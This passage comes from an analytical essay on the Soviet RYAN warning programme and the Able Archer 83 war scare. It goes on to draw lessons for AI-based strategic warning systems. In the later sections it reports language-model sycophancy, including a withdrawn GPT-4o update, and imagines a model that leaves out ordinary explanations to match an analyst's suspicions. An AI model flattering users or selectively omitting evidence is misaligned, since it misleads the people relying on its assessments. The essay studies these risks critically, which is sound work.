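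Vadim Bakatin, the last chairman of the KGB, called the programme "window dressing" and said it consisted of regular statements that a given country was not about to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union. He and Gordievsky may have been describing different years. Both accounts suggest that officers wrote what headquarters expected, but reports like those Bakatin described would have done little to frighten anyone.

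### The East German counterpart

East Germany began its own systematic watch in February 1985, when Erich Mielke, the minister for state security, issued the Stasi's *Order Number 1/85* (1985). The watch used the KGB's five areas and was abbreviated KWA, from the German for "nuclear weapons attack". Wolf's service planned a situation centre with a direct link to the KGB, held annual alert drills, arranged safe houses in West Germany and gave selected agents equipment for sending urgent messages. Until then agents had mostly passed messages through secret meetings and hiding places, which were too slow for a warning of imminent attack.

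Moscow needed this help because Wolf's service may have obtained up to 80 percent of all Warsaw Pact intelligence on NATO, according to German counter-intelligence officials cited by Fischer. Despite the urgent language, the East Germans took more than a year after Mielke's order to set up the situation centre.

Mielke repeatedly asked the KGB to consider other ways a war might start, especially a crisis in central Europe that escalated. Shapkin answered that the KGB was concentrating first on the most dangerous possibility, a surprise nuclear attack, and would take up the others later. Mielke had a good case, since Soviet doctrine expected a nuclear war to grow out of such a crisis, and East Germany would have been one of the first battlefields.

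### Doubts in August 1984

Shapkin was promoting the programme, but he worried openly about error. He told the East Germans that the indicators needed constant revision and that the services must not let the number of Western measures deceive them. He also asked everyone working on RYAN to be clear-headed. Schaefer and colleagues infer that he and Wolf feared a false warning might lead Soviet forces to strike first. Wolf's note records a worry about the quality of the analysis but does not mention that danger.

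Wolf's own doubts are harder to date. In his memoirs, published in 1997, he called the work "a burdensome waste of time" and said that he had to obey orders. According to the 1984 note, his service fully agreed with the KGB's approach, but he could hardly have said otherwise in an official record that went to Mielke. By 1997 he had good reason to distance himself from a discredited programme. Schaefer and colleagues attribute to him a concern about the need to keep checking whether events really amounted to a crisis, but that passage is part of the note's description of the new KGB division.

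### The monthly reports

Twenty of the KGB's monthly reports from August 1986 to April 1989 survive in German translation. In them, analysts recorded ordinary reasons for suspicious activity, a practice that Gordievsky's account leaves out. In October 1986 the KGB (1986) noted tighter police controls in seven countries, including West Germany, France and Japan, and attributed them to the threat of terrorism. The KGB's *About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators* (1987), covering August of that year, linked American and NATO operations "comparable to indicators" to tension in the Persian Gulf.

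*About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators* (1988), the KGB's report for May of that year, recorded two of the signs in the catalogue. US government agencies were unusually busy, and the National Security Council had held extraordinary meetings. The analysts explained that the agencies were preparing for a Soviet-American summit and that the council had been discussing Panama. They could dismiss the meetings as a sign of attack because they had found out what the council was discussing. An officer outside the White House would probably have seen the same cars whatever the subject.

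Much of the material had little to do with an imminent attack. In September 1986 the KGB (1986) reported that the FBI was creating a fingerprint database of people who worked with nuclear material. A year later, in a report on signs of a sudden nuclear attack, its analysts described plans to eliminate NATO's intermediate-range and tactical nuclear missiles.

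## Whether the warning system raised the danger during Able Archer 83

Accounts of Able Archer 83 often combine three claims that need separate evidence: that Soviet leaders feared an attack, that Soviet forces went on alert, and that the RYAN programme caused the fear or the alert. There is a good deal of evidence for the alert, less for the fear, and very little for RYAN's role in either.

### The exercise

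Able Archer was an annual command post exercise, in which headquarters staffs sent each other orders and few troops moved. In 1983 it came at the end of Autumn Forge, a much larger series of exercises that did involve troops. Gordon Barrass, a historian who once served on Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, dated Able Archer 83 to 2 to 11 November. Nate Jones of the National Security Archive used a US Air Force after-action report to correct him in a letter, which Unredacted published as *War Scare* (2017). The exercise is now usually dated 7 to 11 November.

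*The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) recounts NATO's script for the exercise. The war began in Yemen, where local allies drew both superpowers into the fighting. Soviet forces then took Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, and on 4 November they crossed into West Germany using chemical weapons. NATO responded with chemical weapons too, and then with nuclear strikes on East European cities. When these failed to stop the advance, it launched an all-out attack.

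The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board identified two new features of the exercise that had probably worried Moscow. The staffs tested a new procedure for releasing nuclear weapons, which put more emphasis on messages from headquarters to lower units. They also sent messages beforehand that moved imaginary forces from normal readiness through each stage of alert, whereas in earlier years the forces had been on general alert throughout. Anyone listening would have heard NATO appear to prepare for war step by step. Jones, in his commentary for Schaefer and colleagues, adds that the participants put on protective suits and moved to an alternate war headquarters in response to imaginary chemical attacks. During the wider autumn series of exercises, aircraft had carried 16,000 American troops to Europe under radio silence.

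Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) found no evidence for the claim in some accounts that Margaret Thatcher also took part, which would have made the exercise look more serious. Her engagement diary shows that she spent two of the five days in Bonn and had a full schedule of meetings in London. The US National Security Council had directed that Ronald Reagan, his vice-president and the Joint Chiefs of Staff stay out, to make it clear that the exercise was only a rehearsal.

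### The case that the danger was serious

Soviet forces usually responded to Able Archer by collecting more intelligence and raising readiness at a few garrisons. In 1983, according to the Board, they did much more. They put their air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert and flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than in earlier years. From 4 to 10 November they suspended all other flights, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible available for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them. Crews stood at 30 minutes' readiness around the clock, with priority targets assigned. About a third of Soviet Air Force units took similar measures, although words deleted immediately after that claim may have limited it to one region.

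Documents that the US government declassified in 2021 include a report that the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland began loading nuclear warheads onto combat aircraft.

Soviet officers had reason to take a NATO exercise seriously. Their own plans for attacking NATO had long assumed that the attack would start from a large training manoeuvre, and in 1968 the Soviet Union had used exercises as cover for moving troops into Czechoslovakia. The Board also noted that commanders ordered many of the November measures to be carried out secretly so that American intelligence would not detect them. This secrecy counts against the view that the alert was propaganda, because a propaganda alert would have been meant to be noticed.

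The link to RYAN comes from Oleg Gordievsky. He recalled that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent urgent "flash" telegrams to KGB and GRU residencies in Western Europe, reporting an alert at American bases that had not in fact taken place. Schaefer and colleagues quote him as saying the telegrams implied that the countdown to a first strike was "one of several possible explanations" for the alert. Retellings tend to drop the other explanations. The Board, which also gave the date as "8 or 9 November", described a telegram more plainly as an order to report on the alert status of American bases and check for signs of an impending attack. The matching date suggests that the Board's source may well have been Gordievsky, though the footnote is blacked out.

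Soviet publications after the exercise provide some support that does not depend on him. On 19 November Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, wrote in *Pravda* that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from a real deployment for aggression. An article in the February 1984 issue of *Military Thought*, the General Staff's confidential journal, made the same complaint about the exercises of 1983. The National Security Archive has published that article. Ustinov may have been trying to turn Western opinion against the new American missiles, but that motive is less likely to explain an article in a journal with restricted circulation.

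Jones has made the fullest case for danger, in a book whose subtitle calls Able Archer the exercise "That Almost Triggered Nuclear War". The Board took a narrower view, which is easier to defend. It thought the situation could have become extremely dangerous if bad luck or faulty intelligence had led Soviet commanders to mistake an American action for the start of an attack. This could have happened without anyone in Moscow planning a strike, as long as Soviet forces were ready and suspicious enough for a further mistake to matter.

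### The case that the danger was small

The Warsaw Pact knew a great deal about what NATO was doing. In mid-September, the East German defence minister told his country's leader that NATO's autumn exercises would unfold as in previous years. Rainer Rupp, the Stasi's best-placed spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign that the alliance was preparing for war. A Soviet General Staff officer later said that his side listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release network and believed it would recognise a real order. Miles combines these sources with a Czechoslovak military intelligence report that gave Able Archer little more than a page. The report would presumably have been longer if the analyst had thought that NATO had just come close to launching a nuclear war.

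An East German military paper that Miles cites states that the rehearsed escalation to nuclear war came from the exercise's objectives and did not reflect NATO's view of the real situation. The paper is weaker evidence than it looks, because its title names a different 1983 NATO exercise, Wintex/Cimex. Miles applies it to Able Archer because Warsaw Pact observers regularly discussed the two together.

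Soviet officials interviewed after the Cold War mostly denied that there had been a crisis. Andrian Danilevich, the General Staff's chief adviser on nuclear doctrine, remembered "a period of great tension" but said no one had believed there was an immediate threat of a nuclear strike. Georgii Kornienko, the first deputy foreign minister, said Able Archer 83 never came to his attention. After many questions about the exercise, Igor Kondrat'ev of military intelligence told his interviewer that he did not understand the special interest in it.

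Vojtech Mastny, Mark Kramer and Raymond Garthoff reached similar conclusions before Miles did. Miles observes that historians who work in the Warsaw Pact archives tend to find less danger than those who rely on Western files. Kramer suggests that Gordievsky misread reports of unfounded rumours, which would have been easy to pick up around an exercise about nuclear war. The view has gained ground as a correction of a popular myth. Torigian's review of Miles, *Article Review 1024* (2021), begins with other famous Cold War stories that are probably untrue, such as Khrushchev banging his shoe at the United Nations.

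Nobody has found the flash telegrams in an archive. Miles adds that KGB officers who served at the Washington embassy do not remember seeing one, but this is weak evidence that none were sent, because Gordievsky said the telegrams went to residencies in Western Europe.

### Barrass and Fischer

Barrass takes a position between the two. He rejects the claim that the Soviet leadership prepared to strike first, and Miles draws on his work for evidence that Soviet observers knew they were watching an exercise. But he also thinks the episode offers lessons in how to analyse and respond to situations of great tension, a judgment that Jones called compelling even while correcting Barrass's dates. If Barrass is right, misunderstandings were dangerous in the autumn of 1983, although the worst one did not occur.

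Benjamin Fischer moved towards this middle ground. His 1997 monograph for the CIA relied on Gordievsky for Moscow's reaction to the exercise, though it warned that senior Soviet officials said they had never heard of it and that their memoirs did not mention it. In 2014, after reading the East German files, he wrote in his commentary for Schaefer and colleagues that the stark tone of the KGB cables and Gordievsky's accounts had mesmerised most commentators, "I myself the most culpable". He now thought the Soviets had been nervous but not "shaking in their boots". He still described Soviet and East German leaders as genuinely fearful of threats that they exaggerated or imagined. He had mainly changed his mind about how much a few dramatic documents from one defector could prove.

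### Whether leaders feared an attack that week

Yuri Andropov worried about both a deliberate American attack and an accidental war. In July 1981, less than two months after announcing RYAN, he told Erich Mielke that Washington was preparing for war but unwilling to start one. In January 1983 he told Warsaw Pact leaders that it was difficult to distinguish American blackmail from a genuine readiness "to take the final step". The same month he warned the West German politician Hans-Jochen Vogel that a drunken American sergeant might be at the nuclear button. By June he was telling Averell Harriman, a former US ambassador, that war might come through miscalculation. These last two are fears of an accident. RYAN could not have warned of a launch by a drunken sergeant, because it looked for preparations such as filling blood banks, and he would have made none.

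Both sides cite the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. Miles cites them as evidence that Soviet policymakers never envisaged an American surprise attack. The National Security Archive quotes Dobrynin's statement that Andropov was the "probable exception" among the general secretaries he had served, because Andropov, as head of the KGB, did believe that the Reagan administration was actively preparing for war. The two passages are consistent if Andropov was more frightened than his colleagues. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, told the Politburo in May 1983 that he did not think the Americans would dare to use nuclear missiles without enough reason, and that their NATO allies would oppose a first strike.

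Andropov was seriously ill by then. He had not appeared in public since August, and on 7 November he missed the parade for the anniversary of the Revolution. If he had feared an attack that week, he would have had to summon other leaders to his bedside, and his security staff later said no emergency visits took place. Mikhail Gorbachev, who was close to him and sat on the Politburo, said the matter never came up there.

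The Politburo's meetings are the best evidence that Soviet leaders did not fear an attack. It discussed domestic business on 15 November and mostly domestic business on 24 November, when it also decided that Soviet forces would not shoot down the next foreign aircraft to stray into Soviet airspace. But it had held an emergency meeting on 2 September, the day after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. The comparison is less exact than Miles suggests, because by 15 November the exercise had been over for four days and there was no longer an emergency to manage. Still, leaders who thought they had narrowly escaped a nuclear attack the week before would surely have mentioned it.

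The later testimony deserves some skepticism. Many of these interviews took place in 2007, and retired officers had reasons to present themselves as calm professionals. Sergei Akhromeev, first deputy chief of the General Staff in 1983, had a motive to call Gordievsky's claims "self-serving falsifications", since Gordievsky had betrayed the KGB. But the witnesses came from several different services, and reports written at the time in Prague and East Berlin support them. In an interview for Ben Macintyre's 2018 biography, even Gordievsky described the exercise as a sign of growing paranoia but "not a cause of urgent concern".

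Soviet leaders therefore probably feared war in 1983, Andropov more than most, but there is no good evidence that any of them expected it to begin between 7 and 11 November. Some lower-ranking officers may have been less sure that no attack was coming, and the men who asked for 36 reconnaissance flights evidently wanted to check.

### How far the alert went

Few people dispute that some Soviet forces raised their readiness. Viktor Yesin, then serving in the Strategic Rocket Forces, told an interviewer that his unit and other nuclear forces went on "combat alert" and that the chief of the General Staff was constantly monitoring the exercise. Miles also quotes Yesin (spelled Esin) as saying that Soviet commanders knew NATO was holding an exercise and was not really planning a nuclear strike. These recollections are compatible, since a commander who thinks an attack very unlikely can still put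 his unit on alert because an exercise would be a convenient cover for one.

Akhromeev said the armed forces never declared a general alert. Some missile units raised their readiness and held launch drills, but officers in the bunkers were told this was because of the national holiday on 7 November. That may have been the real reason, or it may have been a cover story.

Miles thinks the alert was mainly a reply to NATO, meant to remind Washington that Soviet forces were ready too. This is hard to reconcile with the secrecy the Board reported, although Soviet forces kept many routine matters secret and a partly hidden alert could still have served as a precaution. His argument about dates is stronger. He says the Warsaw Pact alert ended on 9 November, the day the NATO script moved to nuclear weapons, when frightened commanders would have been unlikely to relax. But the Board wrote that Soviet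 forces had evidently ended the alert "by November 11" and that the suspension of flights lasted until the 10th. If the Board's dates are right, the air forces stayed ready through most of the nuclear phase, and his argument is much weaker.

Even a full alert would have left several steps before a launch, which Podvig (2025) describes for strategic missiles in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. In peacetime the command system was physically incapable of carrying out a launch order until leaders issued what Podvig calls a preliminary command, which opened the communication channels. Issuing it probably required the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff to confer on a secure line. The General Staff would then normally wait for confirmation of an attack, typically nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before the leaders gave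 the order to launch. The National Security Archive, which takes the danger seriously, accepts that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch in November 1983.

Podvig also weakens one argument that the Soviets were calm. When Stanislav Petrov judged that the September 1983 satellite alarm was false, the General Staff accepted his verdict at once, and Miles infers that its officers did not seriously expect an attack. But Podvig finds that false alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly and that operators knew the system was unreliable. Because the officers did not trust the satellites, they might have dismissed the alarm just as quickly even if they had been frightened.

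The aircraft in East Germany and Poland are more worrying than the missiles. Podvig explains that the Soviet Union normally kept its non-strategic nuclear weapons apart from the aircraft and launchers that would deliver them, and a separate directorate of the defence ministry held them. Before a pilot could use a bomb, someone had to take it out of storage, transport it and load it. If the Board was right about the helicopters, Soviet forces had already taken some of those steps. Routine weapons movements do not explain the helicopters very well, since most of those movements were by rail.

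The Board's own study contains another possible explanation. In October 1983, before Able Archer began, a new directive required the air forces to review how long it took to prepare nuclear weapons, move them to the aircraft and hand them to the crews. It allowed 25 minutes to load one weapon and 40 for two. The 4th Air Army apparently practised the procedure that month while the chief of the General Staff inspected it. What American intelligence saw in November could have been partly the same drill. The movements would then be a less alarming sign of what Moscow believed, but any crews rehearsing with real weapons would still have had them close at hand.

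### General Perroots's decision

Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US Air Forces Europe, saw the Soviet air forces raise their readiness during the exercise. According to Miles, he feared the worst but instructed American forces not to raise theirs in response, though other accounts say he advised this. He did not know about the flash telegrams, and the Board found that the officers in charge had received no guidance on what unusual Soviet behaviour might mean. It concluded that they had acted correctly "out of instinct".

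Perroots's decision not to raise the alert level mattered because Moscow was asking its KGB residencies to look for signs of an American alert. If American bases in Europe had gone on alert on 9 November, a KGB officer sent to check could have confirmed a report that had been false the day before. Soviet commanders might then have raised their own readiness further, giving the Americans more reason to do the same. This does not show that Perroots prevented a war. If Miles is right about the mood in Moscow, an American alert might only have kept some Soviet pilots on standby in their cockpits for another week. But Perroots could not have known which account was right, and restraint was the safer choice under either because American intelligence had detected no large-scale Warsaw Pact preparations for an attack.

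Perroots became more convinced over the years that war had been close. In January 1989, when he retired as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, he sent a complaint that led to the Board's study. Much of the public evidence for serious danger exists because he kept raising the subject.

### Whether RYAN caused the fear or the alert

The flash telegrams probably did not cause the alert, which seems to have begun before they were sent. The Board dated the first significant Soviet military preparations to 20 October and the suspension of flights to 4 November. The telegrams went out on 8 or 9 November and asked residencies for information that Moscow did not yet have. If Miles's date for the end of the alert is correct, some officers abroad may have received their instructions as the air forces were standing down.

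The flight suspension, from 4 to 10 November, also fell within the period when Soviet intelligence expected Able Archer to take place, 3 to 11 November. If the air force planned the suspension around those dates, it did not need KGB observations such as counts of lighted windows in London. It would have had its own reports on NATO from radio interception and military intelligence.

Nobody has published a VRYAN score or a RYAN report from November 1983. East German records can't replace them, because East Germany's own systematic collection began only in 1985. Miles notes that the KGB documents Gordievsky published do not connect RYAN with Able Archer, and that the connection rests on Gordievsky's testimony.

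Miles does not discuss one other piece of evidence. An officer from another Warsaw Pact intelligence service, whose nationality is blacked out in the Board's study, said he had been "particularly occupied" with a major NATO exercise at about that time. He said he was following a year-old order from Moscow, very probably the RYAN requirement, to look for any sign that the United States was about to launch a nuclear strike. His account suggests that the programme sent officers out to watch the exercise, as Gordievsky had also said, but it does not show that their reports alarmed the people who controlled the bombers.

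The state of the programme is a further reason to doubt that it raised the danger. According to the note that the Stasi forwarded on 7 November, Kryuchkov said in October that the KGB had still made no central decisions on it. Miles concludes from this and similar documents that RYAN was still a research and development project, and that neither intelligence officers nor politicians would have relied on it for a decision about nuclear war.

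Research for RYAN was unfinished, but the London residency had been under orders since February to report at least every two weeks. In November 1983 the KGB was therefore collecting signs of attack without an agreed method for judging them. Such a system might frighten its readers more easily than a finished one, because nobody has yet worked out which reports to ignore. This is a reason to think RYAN could have done harm, but showing that it did would require other evidence.

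In Schaefer and colleagues, Jones points out that the KGB's catalogue of indicators includes several things that happened during the autumn exercises, such as large troop flights, the use of protective clothing and changes in communications. But the surviving catalogue dates from 1984, so an officer in November 1983 could not have used it. Its compilers may have added some of these signs because they had just watched Able Archer.

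The alert is weak evidence that RYAN influenced the Soviet military. Even if the programme had no influence, the air forces would still have known about the exercise, had their new loading procedures to practise, and remembered 1941. An alert would therefore have been nearly as likely without RYAN's influence as with it. This puts the likelihood ratio close to 1, and better evidence that the alert was serious would not raise it much.

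RYAN may have had a slower effect. More than two years of orders not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike could have made officials in Moscow readier to see an exercise as a threat. This is harder to argue for Andropov, who was already worried when he founded the programme. His fear seems to have led him to create it, even if its reports later gave him no reason to relax.

Four years later, KGB analysts described Able Archer 87 calmly in their monthly report. They noted that NATO had "simulated" the change from peace to war and had practised nuclear consultations as part of the exercise. A similar report for November 1983, if one survives in Moscow, would show whether the KGB described Able Archer 83 the same way.

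## The view that computer modelling increased Soviet fear

Blank, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who writes about defence technology, states the case against using machines to infer intent most plainly. In his account, Soviet leaders already feared an American attack, partly because of the German invasion of 1941, and the computer's falling score made them more afraid. They told the KGB to look harder for signs of attack, and officers who privately thought Moscow paranoid reported what they believed it wanted to hear. By November 1983, he writes, the leaders had convinced themselves that an American first strike was probable, so they were ready to mistake Able Archer for the start of one.

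The last part of this account is less well supported than the first. There is no good evidence that Soviet leaders expected an attack that month, and Blank dates the score of 45 to 1983 without support. He also claims that the program reinforced existing fears and that it created a new paranoia. A warning about AI depends only on the first, more modest claim, because a model that turned moderate worry into serious worry would be dangerous even if it had not started the worry.

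The best support for the modest claim is a sentence from the American intelligence estimate of 1988, quoted in the PFIAB report. Its analysts thought it "possible" that the model's results had contributed to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters. Their judgement is cautious and concerns the KGB, not the Politburo, but they had seen the secret reporting on the model.

After recounting the history, Blank asks the Pentagon what happens when machines find patterns that aren't there, how to stop someone with an agenda, such as Andropov, from biasing the data, and what the United States should expect if its adversaries rely on predictive models. These questions would be worth asking even if the computer had played no part in 1983.

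### More careful versions

In *A Stable Nuclear Future*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue more narrowly that officers sent in reports that matched what the leadership already believed, and that the VRYAN model's assessments then strengthened that belief, creating a feedback loop. They suggest that Soviet leaders, as engineers, may have trusted numbers, and they call this trust a precursor to automation bias, the tendency to give up one's own judgement to a machine. They think leaders may rely on such systems too much, but not that the systems are destabilising in themselves.

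The pages of the PFIAB report that they cite as evidence for the loop describe field reporting, mostly from the London residency in early 1984. The Board writes there of a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which leaders' concern produced more reports and the reports produced more concern, but in that passage VRYAN means the collection drive, not the computer model. The Board says that even innocuous public information found its way into "the data base", the term it also used for the model's 40,000 elements. This suggests that the computer was involved, but the KGB could equally have kept a separate database of field reports. The loop is therefore fairly well described, at least for one residency, while the computer's role in it is partly a guess.

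Johnson's *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* repeats the claim about a feedback loop in a footnote. He cites Horowitz and colleagues elsewhere in the article and his wording is close to theirs, so the footnote adds little independent support. He argues that the main danger of AI may be the temptation to act confidently in situations that call for caution. In another article, he argues that AI cannot "effectively, reliably, or safely" complement human judgement of the strategic environment. The Soviet case alone cannot establish this, and Horowitz and colleagues do not go that far, since they see real value in software that scans large amounts of data for unusual military activity.

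Together, these writers describe three ways a model can add to fear. It can make an assumption look like a finding, make a guess look like a measurement, and create a demand for warning signs that people then supply.

### A premise returns as a finding

According to the PFIAB report, many senior KGB specialists had serious reservations about some of Andropov's views but generally accepted the VRYAN model's assumption that American superiority might lead to an attack. The people best placed to challenge the model therefore had no reason to question its premise.

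A present-day system can acquire a premise through the labels in its training data. Designers normally train a model to recognise preparations for an attack by giving it many past cases, each labelled as an attack or not. Horowitz and colleagues point out that there are no real cases of a pre-emptive nuclear attack. Johnson concludes that designers would have to rely almost entirely on simulated data. The labels could then reflect the premises of whoever wrote the simulations.

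Suppose a team writes 1,000 imaginary crises and labels half of them as preparations for attack. The team believes that an attacker would first move its leaders into bunkers, so it has leaders move in 475 of the 500 attack cases and in only 25 of the others. A system could then classify 95 percent of the crises correctly by checking only the bunkers. But a real government might move its leaders because it was afraid of being attacked. The 95 percent would show how well the system had learned the team's opinion, but a general who saw the figure in a briefing would probably mistake it for the system's accuracy in real crises.

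Designers can avoid using labels by training a system only to detect departures from normal activity. Horowitz and colleagues think this could be useful, but such a system can only flag activity as unusual. An analyst still has to decide whether the activity is hostile, and may bring the same premise to that decision.

The choice of real cases for training can have a similar effect. SCSP's *AI for Strategic Warning* (2025), from an American policy group, links the growing interest in such systems partly to reports that commercial AI had predicted events leading up to the invasion of Ukraine. A model trained on that invasion would learn to recognise an army gathering near a border. It might then miss a missile attack launched from ordinary peacetime positions, or treat every large build-up as the start of a war. The KGB institute that drew up the RYAN indicators may have made much the same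 mistake with the German invasion of 1941.

### A number makes a guess look measured

Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each result, such as 0.87 for "attack preparations". Readers will naturally take this to mean an 87 percent chance, but that is correct only if the system is calibrated, meaning that about 87 percent of the results it scores at about 0.87 turn out to be right. A weather forecaster can check this against hundreds of days of rain, but nobody can check it for pre-emptive nuclear attacks, so a score calibrated on simulations is known to be reliable only for the simulations.

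Horowitz and colleagues cite flight simulator experiments in which participants came to trust very good but imperfect automation. The participants missed problems that it had not flagged and followed its advice when their own training suggested that the aircraft was in danger. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft after trusting incorrect signals. The crews made the final decision on whether to fire, but army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question".

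These were quick decisions about aircraft, whereas a head of government reading a monthly estimate would have time to ask how the analysts had arrived at it. People may also trust algorithms too little. Horowitz and colleagues describe research by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster when they see each make a mistake. But this happens only when people see the mistake, and the operators of a strategic warning system can explain away years without an attack, as the KGB's analysts could have done. Such a system could therefore keep people's trust much longer than an inaccurate weather forecast would.

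Wording can create false certainty even without a number. The Soviet satellite system that raised the false alarm of September 1983 gave its report the highest confidence rating, and Stanislav Petrov's screen showed the words "launch" and "missile strike". Petrov put the odds of a real attack at about even. The satellite had detected a flash of light, and Horowitz and colleagues argue that the word "flash" would have been more accurate. The drawback is that the officer must then work out what the flash means. A strategic warning system could similarly report "twelve bombers moved" and leave an analyst to judge whether the moves were "attack preparations".

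### The demand for signs produces signs

Gordievsky's vicious circle is the Soviet example, and the PFIAB report gives instances from March 1984. The London residency learned from a British newspaper about an exercise with cruise missiles at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England. It sent the story to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance", a format it had not used for more than three years. A reader in Moscow could not easily have known that the information was already public. Headquarters also praised the residency for a report on a campaign for blood donors, which showed its officers what kind of report to send.

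A language model can learn to please in a comparable way. Developers train these models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Researchers use the term sycophancy for the resulting tendency to move towards whatever the user seems to believe. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. A system built for intelligence analysts might behave better than a consumer product, but OpenAI had released the update with this fault despite testing it first.

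Suppose an analyst suspects that an exercise is cover for an attack and asks a language model for the evidence. The model produces eight accurate points and leaves out the ordinary explanations because the analyst did not ask for them. The analyst puts the points in a report. A week later a colleague asks the model to summarise recent reporting on the exercise, and it finds a report with eight reasons for concern. The file now looks more worrying, although neither analyst has lied and no new information about the exercise has come in.

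### How far a loop can raise alarm

A simple calculation shows how much the strength of the loop matters. Let *c* be the alarm that comes from real events in each round of reporting, and let *g* be the fraction of the last round's alarm that returns as new alarm. The total then builds up as

c + gc + g²c + g³c + ... = c ÷ (1 − g)

as long as *g* is less than 1. If *c* is 10 units and *g* is 0.5, successive rounds add 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and alarm settles at 20. If *g* is 1 or more, it never settles. All these figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured *g* for the KGB or any other intelligence service.

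| Fraction returned (g) | Alarm settles at | Share due to the loop | Rounds for alarm to halve once the cause ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times its cause | 50% | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5 times its cause | 80% | about 3 |
| 0.9 | 10 times its cause | 90% | about 7 |

A small increase in the loop's strength raises alarm much more when the loop is already strong. Going from a strength of 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the alarm, so a headquarters that became slightly more eager for bad news could become twice as frightened. A strong loop would also keep officials worried for some time after the original reason had gone.

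The Soviet alarm did subside. According to the PFIAB report, KGB officers in London and Moscow felt less urgency by the middle of 1984, and requests for reports were becoming ritualistic. This fits a loop with *g* below 1, but officers may also have got bored, which would have lowered *g*. The calculation cannot show whether a computer was involved, because clerks and telegrams could have fed alarm back to headquarters just as well.

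### Two warning systems reacting to each other

With two states, the loop can run between capitals. Each state sees the other take precautions and takes more of its own. If each has a starting alarm of 1 and adds 0.8 of the other's alarm, then

A = 1 + 0.8B and B = 1 + 0.8A

and both settle at 5. Even if only A has a real cause for concern, it settles at about 2.8 and B at about 2.2, so a state that began with nothing to fear ends up more than twice as alarmed as A was at the start. These figures are illustrative too.

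Restraint by one side helps both. If B stops reacting while A keeps reacting at 0.8, B stays at 1 and A settles at 1.8. General Perroots's restraint in November 1983 in effect brought the American reaction close to zero.

AI systems might react strongly to each other. Horowitz and colleagues observe that a state preparing to strike first can look much like one preparing to launch its missiles before an expected attack destroys them. Johnson adds that a machine would have to interpret the behaviour of the other side's machines as well as its commanders, and might miss an attempt to show resolve while avoiding war. States may also set their systems differently. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues reported that Chinese officials worried most about missing a real attack, while American officials worried more about false alarms. A system built mainly to avoid missing an attack would have to react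 to weaker signs.

NDU Press (2018), the publishing arm of the US National Defense University, describes a fictional case. At 4.47 am a warning system alerts American commanders that Chinese cyber intrusions have risen sharply, military logistics are starting up and Chinese satellites have begun defensive manoeuvres. It also detects a security operation in Beijing, where a large protest is attracting attention online. By 5.00 the White House is discussing a response. If China had a similar system, it might soon detect American staff arriving at headquarters before dawn, and Chinese commanders would have to decide what that meant.

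Speed may be the most important difference from the 1980s. Ten rounds of reporting would have taken about five months at the London residency's fortnightly pace, but they take two and a half hours at 15 minutes per round. Faster rounds leave much less time for someone to doubt the reports and hold back, though they do not change the level at which alarm settles.

### What auditing and retraining can fix

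Defenders of modern systems can reply that engineers can inspect these systems and correct their faults. In Afghanistan, for instance, American analysts used Raven Sentry to predict insurgent attacks. The Decoder's *AI warning system Raven Sentry* reports that the system reached 70 percent accuracy by October 2020, about the same as human analysts, and was still improving when it shut down. The analysts used its warnings to decide where to point satellites and other sensors, and did not treat them as infallible.

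An audit can expose a hidden premise. In the invented example of the bunkers, engineers could remove that one sign, see the accuracy collapse and realise what the system had learned. Retraining would help less, because a nuclear warning system could only train on more simulations, which might replace one team's opinion with another's. Raven Sentry's operators, by contrast, could learn from its errors because insurgents attacked often enough. The KGB could also have audited the VRYAN model, since its own specialists had chosen the weights, but this would have done little good if the auditors had shared the premise.

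Designers can do more about false certainty. They can withhold any probability they cannot check, and they can display what the sensors detected. Training users helps too. Johnson cites research in which people who had learned about automation bias made fewer errors of certain kinds. But he warns that keeping a human in charge is not enough, because people tend to put in less effort when they share a task with a machine, as they do with colleagues.

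Sycophancy is probably the easiest fault to test for, because the test needs no record of past nuclear attacks. An auditor can give a language model the same reports twice, once as a user who expects an attack and once as a user who doesn't, and compare the two assessments. Headquarters' demand for signs of an attack is harder to correct because it arises outside the model. If headquarters asks about blood donors and the number of reports rises from two a month to forty, a model retrained on those reports may treat the increase as evidence of a change at the blood banks. Engineers could guard against this error by recording which reports headquarters had requested, but they would have no control over the requests themselves.

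A state cannot correct another state's reaction by auditing its own warning system. Even if American engineers showed that their system was well calibrated and free of sycophancy, Chinese commanders would still see only the aircraft that the Americans had moved because of its warning.

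## The view that leaders and institutions were at fault

Much of what Blank blames on a computer could have happened without one. People who blame Soviet leaders and the KGB argue that the belief in an American attack came first and an organisation then grew up to serve it. On this view, the VRYAN model only supplied figures to people who had already made up their minds.

### The case that the computer was incidental

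Soviet leaders were talking about war well before Andropov gave his order in May 1981. In June 1980 the Communist Party's Central Committee passed a resolution on the growing danger of war. Late that year Kryuchkov said in a secret speech that the party had told its intelligence services not to "overlook the possibility of a US missile attack on our country". The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board traced this concern to political events that were covered in the newspapers, such as the harsh American reaction to the invasion of Afghanistan and American plans for new missiles.

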